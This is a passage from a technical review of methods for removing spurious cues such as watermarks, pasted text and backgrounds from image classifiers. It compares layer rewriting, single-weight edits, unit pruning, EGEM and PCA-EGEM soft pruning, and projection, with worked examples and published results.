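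In the synthetic tests they made these choices separately for each pair of concept and style. They tuned on 30% of the other restyled pictures, including pictures from classes not used for the edit, and tested on the remaining 70%. They kept the settings that corrected the most errors on the tuning pictures while lowering ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25%. Tuning and testing were properly separated, and fine-tuning was tuned the same way, so the comparison between the two is fair. But the method needed labeled tuning pictures in addition to the three exemplars, because errors can't be counted without labels.

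The snow and iPod tests had too few pictures to set any aside for choosing settings, so Santurkar and colleagues used settings that had worked well in the synthetic study. They report that tuning directly on the small test sets would have given similar results. A user with one watermarked picture could try the same approach. It is uncertain whether this would work for a different network or kind of cue, particularly because the best layer varied so much in Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18 edits.

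A user can, however, adjust an edit's strength after making it. Brown and colleagues mixed the old and new weights of a VGG16 edited for snow as $(1-\alpha)W+\alpha W'$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. As they increased $\alpha$, accuracy on vehicles in snow rose and accuracy on ImageNet generally fell. A user who can measure both could choose an acceptable $\alpha$ without computing a new edit.

### Changing a single weight

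In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller change, editing only one number in the network's last layer. They treated the cue as a class hidden inside the real classes, such as "water background" in a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds, and adapted a method for deleting classes.

To find the right weight, they copy the network and give the copy a new last layer that recognises the cue, here by telling water from land. They train only that layer, so the copy and the original compute the same features. A connection that matters for recognising water in the copy should then also carry information about water in the original.

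They score each connection using two totals for each class $c$ that the copy recognises:

$$A^{c}=\sum_{s\in S_c}a(s),\qquad G^{c}=\sum_{s\in S_c}\left|\frac{\partial L(s)}{\partial w}\right|.$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of pictures in class $c$, $a(s)$ is the activation on that connection for picture $s$, and the gradient $\partial L(s)/\partial w$ measures how strongly the training error $L$ reacts to a small change in the weight $w$. The score for class $c$ is

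$$\frac{H(G)}{H(A)}\,G^{c}A^{c},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the totals across classes, which is low when one class accounts for most of the total and high when the classes share it equally. The method picks the connection with the highest score for the cue.

Dividing by $H(A)$ gives higher scores to connections that are active for one class and quiet for the rest. If a connection's activation splits 90 to 10 between two classes, the entropy is 0.33. For an even split it is 0.69, so the uneven connection scores about twice as high when everything else is equal. Hakemi and colleagues put $H(G)$ in the numerator because, they argue, a weight that affects the error in many classes helps make more distinctions between them.

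This argument motivates the score but doesn't prove that the score finds the best weight. The two totals also overlap, because in a last layer trained with the usual loss, the gradient is the activation multiplied by the prediction error. The experimental support is better. On a small network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, the full score removed individual digits more effectively than activations and gradients without the entropy ratio, and did slightly less harm to the remaining digits.

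### How far the weight moves

The class score is a weighted sum, $y=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b$, which describes a flat surface in the space of features and scores. The vector at right angles to this surface is $(w_1,\dots,w_n,-1)$. Hakemi and colleagues change only $w_j$, and they choose its new value so that the new surface is at right angles to the old one. The two perpendicular vectors must then have a product of zero:

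$$\sum_{k\neq j}w_k^2+w_jw_j'+1=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_j'=-\frac{\|w\|^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j}.$$

This change can be very large. If the chosen weight is 0.1 and the squares of the other weights add up to 0.5, the new weight is $-1.5/0.1=-15$. Hakemi and colleagues therefore usually apply only part of the change, using $r\,w_j'+(1-r)\,w_j$ with $r$ between 0 and 1.

Their term for this, neutralising the feature, doesn't quite fit the algebra. A feature in a weighted sum stops affecting the score when its weight is zero, which in this example happens at $r=0.0066$. Beyond that point, the feature counts against the class it used to support. At $r=0.02$, its weight is about −0.2, twice its original size with the opposite sign.

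Information about a water background probably reaches the last layer through many units, and reversing one unit's weight can offset what the others contribute. This may be why changing one weight is enough. If so, the repair depends on those units' activations staying in roughly the same proportions in new pictures.

### Results against retraining

Hakemi and colleagues used ResNet-50 and three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In their version of MetaShift, the training pictures show cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test pictures show both animals with shelves.

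The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*. Researchers sort the test pictures by class and cue, into groups such as blond men and blond women, and report the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. This differs from artifact accuracy because pictures in separate groups vary in more than the cue.

The table compares the edit with three methods that involve training. Group DRO trains the network with extra weight on whichever group it currently performs worst on. DFR retrains the last layer, and DaC retrains on images made by combining parts of other images. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, calculated by adding the published gap between the two to the worst-group figure.

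| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before editing | 75.3% / 99.7% | 48.8% / 95.9% | 62.1% / 72.9% |
| Single-weight edit | 93.2% / 95.1% | 84.9% / 90.3% | 78.3% / 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 66.0% / 73.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 72.8% / 77.5% |
| DaC | 92.3% / 95.3% | 81.9% / 91.4% | 78.3% / 79.3% |

The edit changes only one number, yet it has the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, though its 0.3-point lead over DFR is within the published margins of error. It ties with DaC on MetaShift. On CelebA it improves worst-group accuracy by 36 points but remains behind several retraining methods, the best of which reaches 91.0%.

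The edit lowered average accuracy by 4.6 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. Some loss is natural, because the cue helped on pictures where it pointed to the right answer. On MetaShift, however, accuracy on both cats and dogs rose until the edit strength $r$ reached about 0.01. At higher values, cats replaced dogs as the worst group, and eventually the edit ruined the classifier.

The edit also uses more data than its size suggests. Hakemi and colleagues trained the copy's last layer on 749 pictures for MetaShift, 16,788 for Waterbirds and 202,599 for CelebA. The last figure is the size of the entire CelebA collection, so it appears to include the test pictures (with labels for gender, not hair colour). The method also needs some pictures labelled for both class and cue, although they list it among those that need no group labels. They need these pictures to choose $r$, because they watch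 the average and the worst group and stop when another group becomes the worst.

Changing one weight can also fail when features overlap. In the digit experiment, the method could not remove the digit 3, probably because it shares most of its features with 8. Hakemi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for CelebA, where gender and hair colour are more entangled in the network's features than birds and backgrounds are. A weight in the last layer also affects the score of only one class, so if a watermark disturbs hundreds of ImageNet classes, changing the carton score won't repair the others. Rewriting an earlier layer can affect all of them at once.

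The method in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) also edits the network directly. It switches off random sets of components, such as filters, and fits a linear model that predicts the effect on each picture. It then removes the components whose absence should help the target pictures most while changing reference pictures least. Using 20 training pictures from each group, it raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 83% on Waterbirds and from 47% to 85% on CelebA. The CelebA edit removed 26 of 22,720 components and lowered overall test accuracy by 5%. Two quite different edits therefore reached about 85% on CelebA's worst group, and both lowered overall accuracy by about five points.

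### Newer architectures and larger attack sets

Most of the 2021 tests used convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are *vision transformers*, which cut a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. Hakemi and colleagues also edited a transformer, ViT-B/16. Worst-group accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.6% on Waterbirds and from 94.1% to 95.4% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on each. The transformer relied on the cues much less to begin with, so there was less to repair.

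There is less evidence for rewriting itself. Brown and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer with the synthetic concepts and styles from 2021, but did not examine how well edits transfer between classes. Transfer between classes was the most important original finding, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a transformer with the original rank-one update.

*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* comes closest to repeating the snow and iPod tests, using three of CLIP's transformer encoders. One of its baselines trains part of the last block so that a picture with text produces the same final representation as the clean picture. This baseline still matches the network's own response, but drops the matrix $C$ and the rank-one limit. The paper's own method measures how text shifts the average representation and moves each picture's representation in the opposite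 direction. It can then train the last block to apply this correction.

| Accuracy on the iPod pictures | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects without text | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Objects with text, before editing | 48.9% | 76.7% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning with labels | 80.0% | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| Matching the clean representation | 97.7% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| Opposite shift, trained into the weights | 98.9% | 99.0% | 93.3% |

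Matching also helped in the snow test, where it raised accuracy from 53–60% to 72–75%. So the general idea seems to work on transformers. But the iPod pictures are still rotated, cropped and recoloured versions of photographs of the same six objects, and the test probably included altered copies of the photographs used to train the edited models. The ViT-B/16 column is also odd, because removing the effect of the text should bring accuracy back to about 75%, the figure for clean objects, but it rose to nearly 99%. The edit must have done something more, perhaps pulling pictures towards the correct classes.

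The last layer was the best one to edit in the VGG16 tests, but it may not be in transformers. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* fine-tuned different parts of a twelve-block ViT-B/16 on 100 pictures of volleyballs that the model had mistaken for basketballs. Changing the feedforward layers (which process each patch separately) in blocks eight to ten gave the best balance between correcting predictions on similar pictures and preserving those on unrelated ones. Changing the attention layers, which exchange information between patches, did more damage to predictions on unrelated pictures. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about rewriting.

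The component-removal method in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* also worked against more than one word. It was tested on a CLIP ViT-B/16 attacked with "taxi", "twitter" and "EU", using a set of 180 pictures. From 15 pairs with pasted text, the method chose 300 components to remove, 0.4% of the total. Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% on new pictures with pasted text, and from 54% to 86% on photographs with real written labels. The edit did not hurt accuracy on clean pictures, which was 95% beforehand. This is much better evidence than the iPod test that such edits work broadly, although three words are still a small sample.

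Pasted text seems to be a reasonable substitute for handwriting, so larger attack sets are easy to make. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), tests on the SCAM benchmark showed that the two have very similar effects, and that text attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) uses an attack set with about 1,000 pictures and 100 classes, on which the written word fooled an unmodified CLIP 50.5% of the time. Changing about 0.02% of the neurons greatly reduced that figure. *Dyslexify* (2025) and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also suppress the parts of CLIP that read text, rather than rewriting its response to a chosen word. The one-word rewrite from 2021 has not yet been tested on an attack set of this size.

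## How artifact-responsive units are found and suppressed

Pruning requires deciding which units carry the cue and how much to suppress each of them. In VGG16, that means choosing among 4,224 convolutional filters. Rewriting a layer does not require this choice, because the exemplar pair fixes the direction of the edit.

### Comparing activations with and without the cue

The most direct approach is to run the same photographs through the network with and without the cue. Bykov and colleagues took 998 ImageNet pictures and pasted a string of seven random characters onto each, with separate sets for Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and for digits. For each unit they computed $A$, the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen plain one. A unit that ignores the watermark scores about 0.5. They rank units by

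$$d=\max(A,\,1-A),$$

which is high for units that the watermark switches on and also for units that it switches off.

Setting a unit to zero needs care when the watermark switches that unit off. This removes the difference between marked and plain pictures, but it does so by keeping the unit off for every picture, as if all of them were marked. This did not matter in Bykov and colleagues' test, because they dropped the highest-ranked units and then trained a new last layer on the rest.

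The score $d$ measures how reliably a unit separates the two sets, not how far the watermark shifts its activation. Suppose a unit's activation varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 3, and the watermark adds 0.5 every time. Then $A$ is only about 0.55 (if the activations follow a bell curve), because the differences between photographs are much larger than the shift. Subtracting the plain activation from the marked one for each photograph would reveal the shift. Without matched photographs, one can subtract average activations instead. Anders and colleagues do this within a single class in their two-class example, so that the difference reflects the artifact and not the class.

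*NeuronTune* (2025) selects units without marked pictures. It compares each unit's activations on pictures the network classifies correctly with those on pictures it gets wrong, and suppresses the units this comparison identifies as biased. The idea is that a network relying on a cue will make mistakes where the cue points to the wrong class. This can work on a watermark only if the sample includes pictures in which the watermark misleads the network, and a collection where only cartons carry the mark has no such pictures.

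### Describing what a unit responds to

Another option is to describe every unit in words and search the descriptions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced a procedure for this called MILAN. It represents a unit by its *exemplar set* $E$, the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask over each image showing where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. It then looks for the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information with that set:

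$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E)=\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d).$$

Here $p(d\mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these image regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any unit at all. A captioning model estimates $p(d\mid E)$, and a language model estimates $p(d)$. Both learned from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units.

Subtracting $\log p(d)$ favours specific descriptions. In a made-up example, people would call a unit's regions "objects" with probability 0.05 and "white letters" with probability 0.03. A plain captioning model would choose "objects". But if people use "objects" for 5% of all units and "white letters" for only 0.1%, the subtraction gives "white letters" the higher score, 3.4 to 0. In practice, MILAN multiplies $\log p(d)$ by 0.2, because subtracting all of it penalises common words such as "the" and produces awkward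 phrases. "White letters" still scores higher with this weighting, at −2.1 compared with −2.4 for "objects".

A keyword search can find units that respond to text by selecting those whose descriptions contain "text", "word" or "letter". This requires knowing what kind of cue to look for, but not having an example of it. The descriptions can be wrong, though. MILAN described one unit that responds to brass instruments as "noodle dishes", and another as "athletes" when the highlighted regions showed the crowd. A keyword search also can't distinguish units that respond to watermarks from units that respond to book titles.

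### Responding to a cue and passing it on

A unit can respond strongly to a watermark without affecting the prediction, because its activation reaches the class score only through the weights and units that follow. For a small change $\Delta a_i$ in each unit, the class score $y$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta y\approx\sum_i \Delta a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}.$$

If the watermark raises one unit by 5 and the score's derivative with respect to that unit is 0.01, the unit adds 0.05 to the score. A unit that rises by only 1 but has a derivative of 2 adds 2. Ranking by activation would put the first unit on top, although pruning it would remove almost none of the watermark's effect on the score.

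*Relevance scores* use both factors. The simplest is the activation times the derivative, $R_i=a_i\,\partial y/\partial a_i$. A common alternative, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score, works backwards, and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2.

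*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) shows how much a filter's activation and relevance can differ. Four filters in a VGG16 respond to buttons and keys on both laptops and remote controls. Two of them, which respond most to round buttons, count towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while a third, which responds most to keyboard layouts, does the reverse. The fourth, filter 446, is active on both kinds of picture and contributes almost nothing to either class, though it is relevant to "typewriter keyboard". A unit's relevance score therefore applies only to a particular class. A filter that is irrelevant to "carton" could still make the model classify a watermarked envelope as something else.

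Relevance can also be computed for directions. For a unit-length direction $u$, *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* defines it as $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$, where $a$ is the activation vector and $c$ measures how the class score responds to each activation. In the same paper, a related method split a layer into four groups of directions, one of which captured VGG16's carton watermark. That group's relevance separated watermarked from plain cartons with an $A$ of 0.909. Subtracting its excess relevance from the carton score leaves the weights unchanged but corrects only that class.

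### Removing a unit and measuring the effect

Relevance estimates what a unit contributes. Removing the unit and running the network again tests this more directly. The concept-relevance work did this for a watermarked picture of a safe, zeroing the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark one after another. The filters had supported the prediction "safe" but were not necessary for it, so the network had other evidence for that picture.

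Filter 361, one of these filters, shows why testing on a single class is not enough. The network uses it to detect similar watermarks on whistles, mops and can openers, so removing it could repair several classes at once. But the network also uses it to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it could make those harder to recognize.

Overall accuracy can easily hide damage to individual classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments in which removing most single units barely changed accuracy, and a unit's preference for a class poorly predicted the size of the effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on individual classes instead and found that this preference predicted the damage reasonably well. The two results are compatible because ruining a single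 ImageNet class barely changes overall accuracy.

The other difficulty is redundancy. If two units both detect a watermark and the next layer responds when either is active, removing just one changes nothing, so each looks harmless when tested alone. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites redundancy to explain why removing units one at a time and removing them cumulatively led to different conclusions about whether selective units matter. A sensible test for a watermark would therefore remove candidate units both individually and in groups, and measure each class's accuracy on pictures with and without the watermark.

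MILAN's text-editing experiment used removal only to rank text units for pruning. It removed each unit in turn, measured the drop in accuracy on held-out pictures, and then pruned the units with the smallest drops first. These are the units that matter least to accuracy on those pictures, which may not be the ones that cause the most errors when the text is misleading. The held-out pictures came from a training set in which half the pictures had the correct class name written in the corner, so removing a unit that helped the network read those names would lower accuracy, and the unit would be pruned later.

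### Hard pruning

Setting a unit's output to zero has the same effect as setting all of its outgoing weights to zero, because the next layer receives only the product of the two. Setting the incoming weights to zero is slightly different, since the unit may still produce a constant output from its bias.

Setting a unit's output to zero can change how the network processes clean pictures. Suppose a unit averages 5 on clean pictures and feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.4. Setting its output to zero lowers the next layer's sum by an average of 2, even on pictures without a watermark. Replacing the output with its clean average avoids this shift. If a unit is active only when a watermark appears, its clean average is zero, so the two methods are the same.

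The larger drawback is that hard pruning can only keep or remove a whole filter. Removing a filter like number 361 eliminates its response to watermarks, but also its response to whiskers.

### Soft pruning without an example of the artifact

Most of these selection methods require someone to know about the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting a classifier and found that needing labels for which pictures contain the cue was a serious practical obstacle. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic method they tried worked poorly when very few pictures went against the correlation.

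Linhardt and colleagues' soft-pruning rule, *explanation-guided exposure minimization* (EGEM), does not need these labels. It keeps units' contributions on clean pictures that the network classifies correctly and for reasons that look sound, and otherwise makes the network as unresponsive as possible.

The derivation starts from the relevance that passes through one connection, from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. For the simplest relevance score it is

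$$R_{ij}=a_i\,w_{ij}\,d_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight and $d_j$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to unit $j$'s input. EGEM chooses new weights that minimise

$$\sum_{ij}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(a_iw_{ij}d_j-a_iw_{ij}^{\text{old}}d_j\big)^2+\lambda\,\big(w_{ij}d_j\big)^2\Big],$$

with the average $\mathbb{E}$ taken over the clean pictures. The first term penalises any change in what the connection contributes on those pictures. The second penalises the connection's sensitivity, meaning what it would contribute for each unit of activation. Because $a_i$ does not appear in the second term, the penalty applies in full to a unit that stays silent on all the clean pictures. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

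Each weight appears only in its own part of the sum, so one can minimise the parts separately. Treating $d_j$ as fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $w_{ij}$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]\,(w_{ij}-w_{ij}^{\text{old}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]\,w_{ij}=0,$$

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]}\;w_{ij}^{\text{old}}.$$

If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2d_j^2]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]$, and $\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]$ cancels. Every weight leaving unit $i$ then shrinks by the same factor,

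$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda},$$

so one can leave the weights alone and multiply the unit's output by $c_i$ instead. Independence is only an approximation. In a network with rectifiers, $a_i$ helps to determine whether unit $j$ is active, and $d_j$ is zero when it is not.

The constant $\lambda$ is the mean square at which a unit keeps half its output. With $\lambda=1$, a unit with a mean square of 9 on clean pictures keeps 90% of its output, and one with a mean square of 0.01 keeps about 1%. If a watermark later raises the second unit's output to 10, the next layer receives about 0.1.

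The formula also suppresses legitimate features that are rare. Suppose a unit outputs 3 on every picture of one class and 0 on all others. If the clean sample covers ten classes equally, the unit's mean square is 0.9 and it keeps 47% of its output. If the sample covers 1,000 classes equally, its mean square is 0.009 and it keeps less than 1%, as the watermark detector does. The factor ignores relevance because $d_j$ has dropped out. A very active unit with no influence on the prediction therefore keeps nearly all its output, which is harmless, but the factor also shrinks low-activity units that the network depends on, which does harm.

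For a convolutional filter, the rule sums the activations over the map and multiplies the whole map by one factor. The rule follows exactly from the objective only for idealised convolutions without edges, so it is an approximation in ordinary networks.

A single value of $\lambda$ would not suit every layer, because activations differ in scale. Linhardt and colleagues instead set a ceiling on the average factor in each layer,

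$$\tau_l=1-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{l-1}{L-1},$$

where $l$ counts the $L$ layers being pruned. With five layers and $\alpha=0.2$, the ceilings are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so pruning becomes stronger towards the output. A search finds the $\lambda$ that meets each ceiling, which leaves only $\alpha$ to choose. They use the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps accuracy on held-out clean pictures within the chosen tolerance.

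### When objects and artifacts share units

Unit-wise pruning fails when the same units respond to both the object and the artifact. For example, two units might have activations that average zero on clean pictures. Objects move them together, so the activations are $(o,o)$, with a mean square of 9 in each unit. The artifact moves them in opposite directions, adding $(t,-t)$. With $\lambda=1$, pruning multiplies both activations by 0.9, so 90% of the artifact's signal remains. A larger $\lambda$ would shrink the object's signal by the same factor as the artifact's.

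The clean pictures nevertheless contain the information needed to separate the two, because the units never move in opposite directions there. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary, in order of how much they vary. In this case the directions are

$$U_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\qquad U_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1).$$

On clean pictures, the coordinate along $U_1$ is $\sqrt2\,o$, with a mean square of 18, and the coordinate along $U_2$ is always zero. The extended method, PCA-EGEM, applies the same factor to these coordinates instead of to the units:

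$$h_k=U_k^\top(a-\bar a),\qquad c_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]+\lambda},\qquad a\leftarrow\bar a+\sum_k c_k h_k U_k,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation vector on the clean pictures. The factors are $18/19\approx0.95$ for $U_1$ and 0 for $U_2$. Objects keep 95% of their signal and the artifact disappears.

Real artifacts will rarely be so easy to separate from objects. Suppose the artifact moves only the first unit, by $t$. Half of that shift, $(t/2,\,t/2)$, lies along the object direction and survives almost intact, while the other half, $(t/2,\,-t/2)$, vanishes. This leaves about $(0.47t,\,0.47t)$, which is identical to the signal from a weak object. Unit-wise pruning would have left $(0.9t,\,0)$, so PCA has helped, but no choice of $\lambda$ can remove the rest without also removing the signal from objects. The same problem arises if the clean pictures contain something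 that resembles the artifact, such as lettering on a parcel, because they then also vary along the artifact's direction.

With a copy of the artifact, one can check beforehand how many units respond to it. Linhardt and colleagues divide the length of the activation change, $\|\Delta a\|_2$, by the sum of its absolute values, $\|\Delta a\|_1$. The ratio is 1 if only one unit changes, 0.71 for the two-unit artifact above, and 0.04 if the change spreads evenly over 512 units.

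PCA-EGEM can also suppress directions the network uses, because it keeps the ones that vary a lot. For example, the four button filters tend to rise together, so the main component would be their shared response to buttons, but the network tells laptops from remote controls by the small differences between the filters. A large enough $\lambda$ would shrink those differences first. The relevance method in *Disentangled Explanations* avoids this problem when choosing directions, because it selects for high values of $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$ instead of high variance, but it requires the network's response for a chosen class as well as its activations.

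The PCA version is closely related to a simpler repair of the last layer, which Linhardt and colleagues use as a baseline. It keeps the class scores on clean pictures close to their old values while penalising large weights, and the solution is

$$w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Sigma\,w_{\text{old}},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

Along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\sigma_k$, this multiplies the old weights by $\sigma_k/(\sigma_k+\lambda)$, which equals the PCA-EGEM factor when the activations have zero mean. Apart from scaling, $\Sigma$ is also the matrix $C$ that protects ordinary images during rewriting. Both approaches therefore alter the weights more freely along directions that are rare in the sample.

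### Projection as a weight edit

When the artifact's direction is known, one can remove it directly. Let $u$ be a vector of length one along that direction. The projection $(I-uu^\top)a$ subtracts the part of $a$ that lies along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the next layer computes $Wa+b$, then

$$W\big[(I-uu^\top)a\big]+b=\big[W(I-uu^\top)\big]a+b,$$

so projecting the activations is the same as replacing the next layer's weights with

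$$W'=W(I-uu^\top)=W-(Wu)u^\top.$$

This is a rank-one update. Pruning a single unit is the special case in which $u$ is a coordinate axis, so $Wu$ is the column of weights leaving the unit, and the update sets that column to zero. Soft pruning with a factor $c$ subtracts only $(1-c)(Wu)u^\top$. If other layers take the same activations as input, as in a ResNet with skip connections, their weights need the same edit.

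The earlier watermark, which raised two units by 3 and 4, lies along $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Suppose the next layer weights these units by $(2,\,1)$, so the watermark adds 10 to its output. Removing the first unit reduces this to 4, and removing the second reduces it to 6. If we instead project $u$ out of the weights, $Wu=2$ and the new weights are $(2,1)-2\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, so the watermark adds 0. But a legitimate feature that raises only the second unit by 1 used to add 1 to the output and now subtracts 0.6.

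Anders and colleagues set every picture's component along $u$ to the clean average instead of to zero. With $z$ as the average clean activation vector, the weights change as before and the bias becomes $b+Wuu^\top z$. Clean pictures are then almost unaffected, provided they vary little along $u$. Anders and colleagues call it a strong assumption that all other concepts are orthogonal to the artifact. The example violates this assumption, which produces the negative weight.

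Projection is also a special case of the rewriting formula. With $u$ as the key, zero as the target value and the identity in place of $C$, the closed-form update reduces to $W-(Wu)u^\top$. Using the real $C$ gives a different result if the units are correlated. Pruning one unit this way in effect replaces its output with its best linear estimate from the other units, instead of with zero. This preserves more of the network's behaviour on clean pictures, but the watermark can still influence the edited layer if those other units respond to it too.

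## Pruning tests in which the experimenters control the artifact

Experimenters can measure a watermark's effect by pasting it onto every test picture and comparing the classifier's accuracy with and without it. Little else can explain the difference, because the pictures are otherwise the same. Photographs that already carry a watermark may differ from unmarked ones in many other ways, such as who took them.

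The two accuracies also cover the cases in between. If a randomly chosen share $p$ of the pictures carries the mark, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}}+p\,A_{\text{artifact}}.$$

With accuracies of 80% and 60%, a collection in which a quarter of the pictures are marked should give 75%.

Linhardt and colleagues point out that adding the artifact to every test image is not the worst case, because the class that had the artifact in training also receives it. Suppose cartons had a watermark in training, and adding it to every test image raises accuracy on cartons from 80% to 95% but lowers accuracy on crates from 80% to 45%. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 70%, although accuracy on crates falls by 35 points.

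In some tests, the experimenters plant the artifact in the training data and train a new network. In others, the network has already learned a real artifact from a public dataset, and the experimenters only paste copies of it onto the test pictures. The second kind is closer to the practical problem.

### Deleting text units

For the editing experiment in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the experimenters added the artifact to the training data themselves. They took 1,000 pictures from each of ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half of them. They then trained a new ResNet-18, keeping a tenth of the pictures for validation. The test set had 100 pictures per class, each with a randomly chosen class name written on it.

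The network classified 58.8% of these test pictures correctly, compared with 69.9% when the pictures had no planted text, an artifact gap of 11.1 points. About one random name in ten matches the picture by chance, so names that were always wrong would probably have lowered accuracy more.

The keyword search of MILAN's descriptions found 300 text units among the 1,024 examined. The experimenters removed them one at a time, starting with those that mattered least to validation accuracy. After 13 removals, accuracy on the randomly labelled pictures had risen by 4.9 points, to 63.7%. When they ordered all the units in the same way, ignoring the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point, so the descriptions helped to find the right units.

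The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because finding the best number of units to remove required the test pictures with random names. Someone using only the validation pictures would stop just before accuracy on them fell permanently. They would remove eight units and gain 3.1 points, or 31 of the 1,000 test pictures, leaving nearly three quarters of the gap.

The order of removal is a more likely cause of the large remaining loss than a failure to learn the objects, since the same network scored 69.9% without the text. The units that were best at reading names were left until last, and the stopping rule counted their removal as damage because half the validation pictures carried the correct name. The procedure therefore tended to spare the units most likely to cause errors when the name was wrong.

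Redundancy probably also contributed. The thirteen units are only 4% of the 300, and the others may have carried much of the same information. Some text units may also help to recognise objects, so removing more of them could make recognition worse. A better test would rank units by the errors they cause on a few pictures with wrong names. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* used a similar method to remove components from CLIP and recovered far more of the lost accuracy, although CLIP is a very different network.

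### Pruning with clean pictures only

Linhardt and colleagues tested their two soft-pruning rules, EGEM and PCA-EGEM, in a harder case where the user has no picture of the artifact. They planted the artifact in the training data only for the digit network, while the other networks had learned theirs from existing datasets.

| Task | Artifact | Share of the affected class marked in training | Network |
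| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three-pixel mark on the digit 8 | 70% | Small convolutional network |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | Coloured patch on pictures of moles | 1.5% | VGG16 |
| Carton against crate, envelope or packet | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | ResNet-50 |
| Mountain bike against tandem | Grey frame | 2.8% | VGG16 |

Each method received 700 clean, correctly classified pictures per class, with pictures repeated where a class had too few. The main comparison methods were refitting the last layer to the correct labels and fine-tuning the whole network. A third method refitted the last layer to the network's own earlier scores.

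On the digits, the original network lost about 30% of its clean accuracy when every picture had the mark. Both pruning rules reduced the gap between clean and marked accuracy almost to zero. But every other method also brought both accuracies to within 4% of the original clean accuracy, so the methods differ little on this task.

The skin lesions were harder, and no method removed the patch's influence completely. PCA-EGEM kept its clean accuracy and was the only method to raise artifact accuracy by more than ten points. Full fine-tuning improved clean accuracy but left artifact accuracy almost unchanged. Training on pictures without patches does little to weaken the network's response to patches, at least with so few pictures.

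PCA-EGEM was also the most robust method on the carton tasks, except when the alternative was an envelope. In that task, full fine-tuning had the best accuracy on both clean and marked pictures. Linhardt and colleagues attribute PCA-EGEM's weaker result to pruning too strongly rather than to a basic limit of the method.

The published error bars understate the uncertainty in these ImageNet results. Each task has only 50 test photographs per class, plus a mirror image of each. At 80% accuracy, 100 independent photographs give a standard error of four percentage points, and mirror images add little new information. The error bars come from repeating the repair five times, so they leave out most of the uncertainty from having so few test photographs.

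### The mountain bikes

None of the methods raised artifact accuracy on the mountain-bike task. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the frame had little effect to begin with, so the useful features lost in the repair outweighed any gain.

Part of the gap may come from how they added the frame. To avoid covering the edges of a photograph, they shrank it to fit inside the frame, so the marked pictures also show smaller bicycles. Suppressing the network's response to frames would not close any part of the gap caused by this change in size.

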